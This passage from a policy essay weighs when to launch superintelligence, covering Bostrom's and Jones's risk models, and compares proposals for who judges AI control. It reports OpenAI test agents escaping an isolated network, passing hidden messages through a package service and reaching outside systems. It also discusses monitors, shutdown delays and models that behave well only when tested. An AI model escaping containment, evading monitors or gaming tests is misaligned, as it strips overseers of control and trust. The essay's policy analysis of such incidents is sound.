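In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom also says that waiting 50 years to launch might be best if people became confident that medicine would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, because the wait would then lead to no more deaths than a ten-year wait would now. Tool AI might supply such medicine, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely that is.

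### Counting people who don't exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who could ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for one billion of them, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, about the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. He therefore wrote that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

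The two papers are consistent, because the 2003 essay noted that anyone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed. Counting future people doesn't always justify a long wait, since something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay at p = 20% would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.08 percentage points to offset the added danger. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

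In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several critics attacked the person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that living people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for ageing parents favours speed. He said the view might be one part of a more plausible position, but he wouldn't argue that it is correct.

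Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but could otherwise live happily until they died. He is confident that almost all would call it a catastrophe, although no one alive would lose any years of life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Both can be right, since people may care a good deal about future generations but much less than they care about themselves.

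One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their wait before launch grows from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of catastrophe at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. In this example, most of the case for launching quickly depends on giving future people no weight.

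### How much extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence might make people rich without making them live longer. Charles Jones, the economist who studies weak links, asks how much risk that would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures how good a year of life is with the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is a person's consumption, with today's American average set to 1. Being dead counts as zero, and ū is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive. The number γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes ln c.

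Jones sets ū using the amounts of money Americans accept in return for small risks of death. These amounts imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. With γ = 1, this gives u = 6 + ln c, which rises without limit as people get richer. With γ = 2, it gives u = 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7 however rich people become.

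In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of ending humanity. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth.

- With γ = 1, they reach that point after 40 years. Consumption has grown 55-fold, and they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.
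- With γ = 2, they reach it after four and a half years. Consumption has grown by 57%, and the total risk is 4%.

Richer people have more to lose and gain less from further growth, so they should stop sooner. For the same reason, Jones expects people in poor countries to accept larger gambles than people in rich ones.

His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

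| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7%. Infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway. Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more plausible, since at 1 or below people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth.

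Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, on top of a 1% annual chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

In both Bostrom's and Jones's work, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on superintelligence extending life. Whether it could do so is much less certain than whether it could make people richer, because nobody has shown how far medicine can slow ageing.

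Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make people accept more risk. When he discounts the future very little, the largest acceptable risk for infinite wealth at γ = 2 falls to 3%, but it rises to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. The second figure seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but Bostrom's essay assumes people can wait and still get the benefit later. In Jones's model, they must use AI now or never, so refusing it deprives all future generations of longer lives. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall may be better where possible.

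### Guessed probabilities

Jones describes his 1% yearly risk as "completely made up". Under his first model, people should never start if the risk is 2%, because the expected loss in the first year exceeds the gain. Estimates of the chance of losing control range from negligible to nearly certain, so a calculation whose answer changes between 1% and 2% can't settle what to do.

The speed of safety progress matters as much, and researchers know even less about it. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50%, launching immediately is best if the risk falls by 1% a year, and waiting more than nine years is best if it falls by 10%. Calculation errors can matter too. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden announced that a coding error had affected the results, and that the corrected code produced some cases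 in which pausing was best.

The break-even calculation is still useful because it requires an easier judgment than estimating the exact risk. Someone who thinks the risk is between 10% and 50% only has to judge whether a year's work would lower it by more than 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

People can also decide when to launch as they learn more about the risk. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. In one scenario, using the tests lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

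### Risk without consent

A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's argument doesn't account for the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that someone can analyse the options without deciding who should choose between them. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it means a favourable result wouldn't give a company the right to go ahead.

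No single launch date would suit everyone. If the risk p is 20%, a person with a 5% chance of dying in the coming year should want to wait only if the delay cuts that risk by at least four percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, a cut of 0.06 points is enough to justify waiting. An average hides this conflict, and launching early for the sake of the old and sick would impose most of the added danger on the young.

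Averages also ignore whether everyone would die together. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live 1,400 years in either case. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably end humanity. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. Jones notes a similar limitation in his own model and says that treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths could lower the risk worth taking.

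The people most likely to make the decision may be the wrong ones to trust with it. Binder argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. Bostrom adds that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence.

But delay also affects people without their consent, so requiring everyone's consent can't be the answer. One participant in the discussion argued that if someone blocks a cure and he then dies of cancer, that person has harmed him. Another replied that the cancer would have killed him, and that blocking the cure would only have denied him a possible benefit. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and on that view those who want to launch have more to justify than those who want to wait. But the distinction becomes less persuasive as the cure becomes more certain and the danger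 smaller.

### When delay doesn't buy safety

The break-even calculation assumes that people use the extra year well. Suppose a year's pause would cut the risk by two percentage points if researchers used it well, but there is only a one-in-four chance that they would. The expected cut is half a point, slightly less than the 0.61 points needed to break even at a risk of 20%. People would go on dying during the pause whether or not the research succeeded.

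Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Work might move to secret programmes, armed forces or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A government strong enough to enforce a ban might become oppressive, and a temporary ban might become permanent. If only one developer stops and a more reckless rival launches on the original date, the pause causes no delay and increases the risk.

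A critic in the discussion replied that several of these cases describe a failed pause, and so don't count against a successful one. That is right, but people can only choose to attempt a pause, so the chance of failure belongs in the calculation. The calculation also depends on the kind of pause. A leading developer that uses its lead to test a finished system needs no new law or treaty, and can study the system it is worried about. But its pause ends when a rival catches up, and Bostrom thinks any lead a company now has is only a few months.

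## Who decides whether control is good enough?

AI developers now make most of the judgments about whether people can control a system well enough to train or release it. Proposals for changing this differ in who would judge, what evidence a developer would need, and what would happen if the evidence fell short.

### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton joined a call to ban superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 71,000 people have signed. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest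 group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. Scientists have no procedure for declaring a consensus, and a government that wanted a particular answer could choose a panel that would give it.

Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark claims that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he seems to be counting everyone outside that 5%, which probably includes people with no firm opinion.

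### Tegmark against Ball

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that anyone could turn the statement into a good law. He debated it with Tegmark in late 2025, and the transcript is in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would probably ban useful systems too. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer, and done a century's worth of science in a decade. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't expect it to pose the dangers Tegmark fears. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest he was right that AI can far surpass people in some fields without taking control of anything.

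Tegmark replied that the law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Each company would then have to convince independent experts, with no money at stake, that its system would not cause them. Regulators would classify systems by risk, as they do with medicines, so an AI that designs DNA would face many more checks than a translation program. Tegmark expects nobody could yet make the case for a superintelligence, so this licensing system would amount to a ban.

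His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it without better evidence. This history supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

Ball answered that a company can't prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as what the turbine blades are made of, and about how the company manages risk, rather than for proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model.

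He also expected side effects. Once a regulator could block AI models, industries that felt threatened would press it to block those that might cost jobs. Rules can also outlast the science behind them. Ball thinks the FDA's large trials, which measure average effects across many patients, are poorly suited to personalised cancer treatments. A ban on superintelligence would need an exception for some approved group, because researchers have to build at least parts of one to find out whether it is safe, and that group might become a monopoly.

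Ball would let companies release new technology, let courts deal with the harm it causes, and write standards as experience accumulates. He conceded that this works badly for the largest risks. If an AI company worth $1 trillion caused a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the victims could recover at most 1% of their losses, and the company would have had little financial reason to care about the rest. Tegmark agreed that people had learned to make cars and fire safer through accidents, but said that with superintelligence, as with the hydrogen bomb, even one mistake is too many.

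Evidence has changed Ball's mind before. In 2024 he opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he wasn't convinced that larger models would become dangerous. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned step by step and was much better at biology and hacking, and Ball supported a narrower bill the next year. He told Tegmark that if someone could give a testable description of a safe model, he would favour making it a standard.

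Until someone shows whether control is good enough, the launch decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Tegmark would put it on the developer, which would stop the launch, while Ball would put it on those who want restrictions, which would let the launch go ahead.

### Companies that judge themselves

Ball suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow a government. But a model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated network during an internal cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), the agents left each other messages by writing files to a service for storing software components, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They reached the internet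 through the same service.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026). On 20 September another agent used a configuration error to get out and send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

The company now trains such models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system fails, the most advanced research models stop.

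The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In the September incident, monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch would have shortened only whatever part of that delay came after the decision to stop. OpenAI has since dealt with this particular case by pausing work automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

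Stopping a model is one part of what OpenAI wants to demonstrate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company proposes that developers should have to document safety before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already write safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI.

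OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards have to pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Once employees can use the model, it can have access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, so alignment matters much more.

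Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an advisory group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company has sometimes decided against its commercial interests. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it held back models including GPT-6.1 Astra when they needed more time to meet its standards. Outside testers examine its most capable models before release, but they can't veto a release.

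California is asking a court to decide instead. EconoTimes reports that the state has sued OpenAI over at least 80 cases of agents escaping from test environments and wants an order requiring safeguards. This is close to Ball's preferred method, and in practice it means the court will rule only after the escapes have happened.

### Slowing down together

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause by OpenAI and its rivals, but Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

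In July, more than 1,100 scientists and employees at AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. They argued in their letter, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that society "may need the option to buy time", but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. Tegmark compared the proposal to building brakes, which must be in place before a driver needs to use them.

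Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which models become more capable, so that work on safety can keep up. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His November outline for a law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five parts:

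- Developers assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the company.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like that of its employees.
- Speed limits prevent fully automated self-improvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Government can hold back training that is too risky.

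Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. They could see problems that a company might leave out of a report, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable. If complying with a law cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million would spend all of it. Lawmakers could protect most small companies by exempting less capable models, but a start-up trying to challenge the leaders would still face the full cost.

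Critics who want stricter rules suspect Anthropic too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would have put the burden of proof on the government, as Ball wants, although Anthropic's chief executive publicly favours more caution.

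### From promises to law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's main commitments, which include internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

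The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will therefore start work before they know what to check. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to fail a client that could hire someone else. The government could remove that incentive by assigning the auditors.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to the Senate. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory audits and government-set safety standards.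 OpenAI also says it wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of them yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares the proposals with the other ways of judging control.

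| Proposal | Who judges | What evidence counts | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong support | The ban continues |
| Tegmark's licensing system | Independent experts | The developer's case that harm is unlikely | No release |
| Ball's approach | Courts, later standards bodies | Harm that has happened, or a clear link to it | Damages, then new rules |
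| OpenAI's reviews | OpenAI's managers and board | Its own tests, with some outside testing | It pauses or holds back the model |
| White House accord | Companies and the auditors they hire | Audits of internal controls | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal regulator | Evaluations, without binding safety standards | The government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Evaluations before release | No approval, so no release |
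| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Evaluations and what the evaluators observe | The government can block the model or limit the pace of development |

The MONITOR Act is closest to what Tegmark described to Ball. But approval before release would not have prevented the escape in July, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the problem sooner, which is an advantage of the SAFE AI Act. However, most of that act's measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every 131 days, as METR has measured, it would grow about 18-fold in that time.

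### An agreement between rivals

President Trump says he doesn't want to restrict American companies so much that China overtakes them. Ball likewise thinks that slowing down while others don't would be very damaging. Tegmark answers that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, so there is nothing to gain by being first. Their disagreement is largely about premise 4. Whether a country has a strong reason to race or to stop depends on whether it expects to control its superintelligence.

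Tegmark argues that the Chinese government would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He points to China's restrictions on AI companions and its requirement to label AI-generated content. These rules show that China is willing to regulate AI companies, but not that it would give up a military or economic advantage.

Chinese statements in November 2026 are more relevant. China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that some of the party's theorists share Tegmark's fear, but it does not commit the government to any policy.

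The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can help after an accident, but it depends on each country's honesty. An agreement to stop would need some way to catch cheating. Suppose a country would gain G from a secret project that succeeded and lose L if others discovered it. If the chance of discovery is D, cheating pays on average when

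(1 − D) × G > D × L

or when D is less than G / (G + L). If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors have to catch at least 90% of secret projects. Inspectors with a 20% chance of finding a project each month would need 11 months to reach that level. A project that finished in six months would escape them about a quarter of the time.

Tegmark notes that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made agreements on nuclear weapons despite little trust in each other. Their 1979 treaty limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites can also see large data centres, but not what the chips inside are computing. Checking compliance also gets harder as AI gets cheaper. If costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a secret project would become about 250 times cheaper in four years, and inspectors would have many more buildings to check.

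### Standards without a test

Any of these laws would work better if regulators had a reliable test of control. Running a model many times and counting its failures is not enough. If a model fails dangerously with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, or about 30,000 trials for a chance of one in 10,000. Nuclear engineers can't run a reactor for 30,000 years before approving it, so they calculate the risk of a meltdown from what they know about pumps, valves and other parts. Researchers don't understand the parts of an AI model well enough to do this. A model that recognises a test might also behave well in all 30,000 trials and badly afterwards.

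OpenAI's latest proposal has the same gap. The company wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

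Luuk suggests that governments could limit which actions a system may take, how much damage those actions could do, and what dangerous knowledge it can reach, instead of how intelligent it is. These limits are easier to observe, since an inspector can check whether a system has a password or can operate a machine without deciding whether it counts as superintelligent. The July escape exposes a weakness in this approach, because OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them. An inspector would have to check what a system can break into as well as what it has permission to do, which gets harder as the system gets better at hacking.

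Lawmakers could still set standards for what regulators can already measure, such as how quickly a company detects an escape, how long it takes to stop a model, and whether it reports incidents. A company that failed these checks would clearly be unready to run a more capable model, but passing them would show only that it can contain its present models, which is weaker evidence that it could contain a superintelligence.
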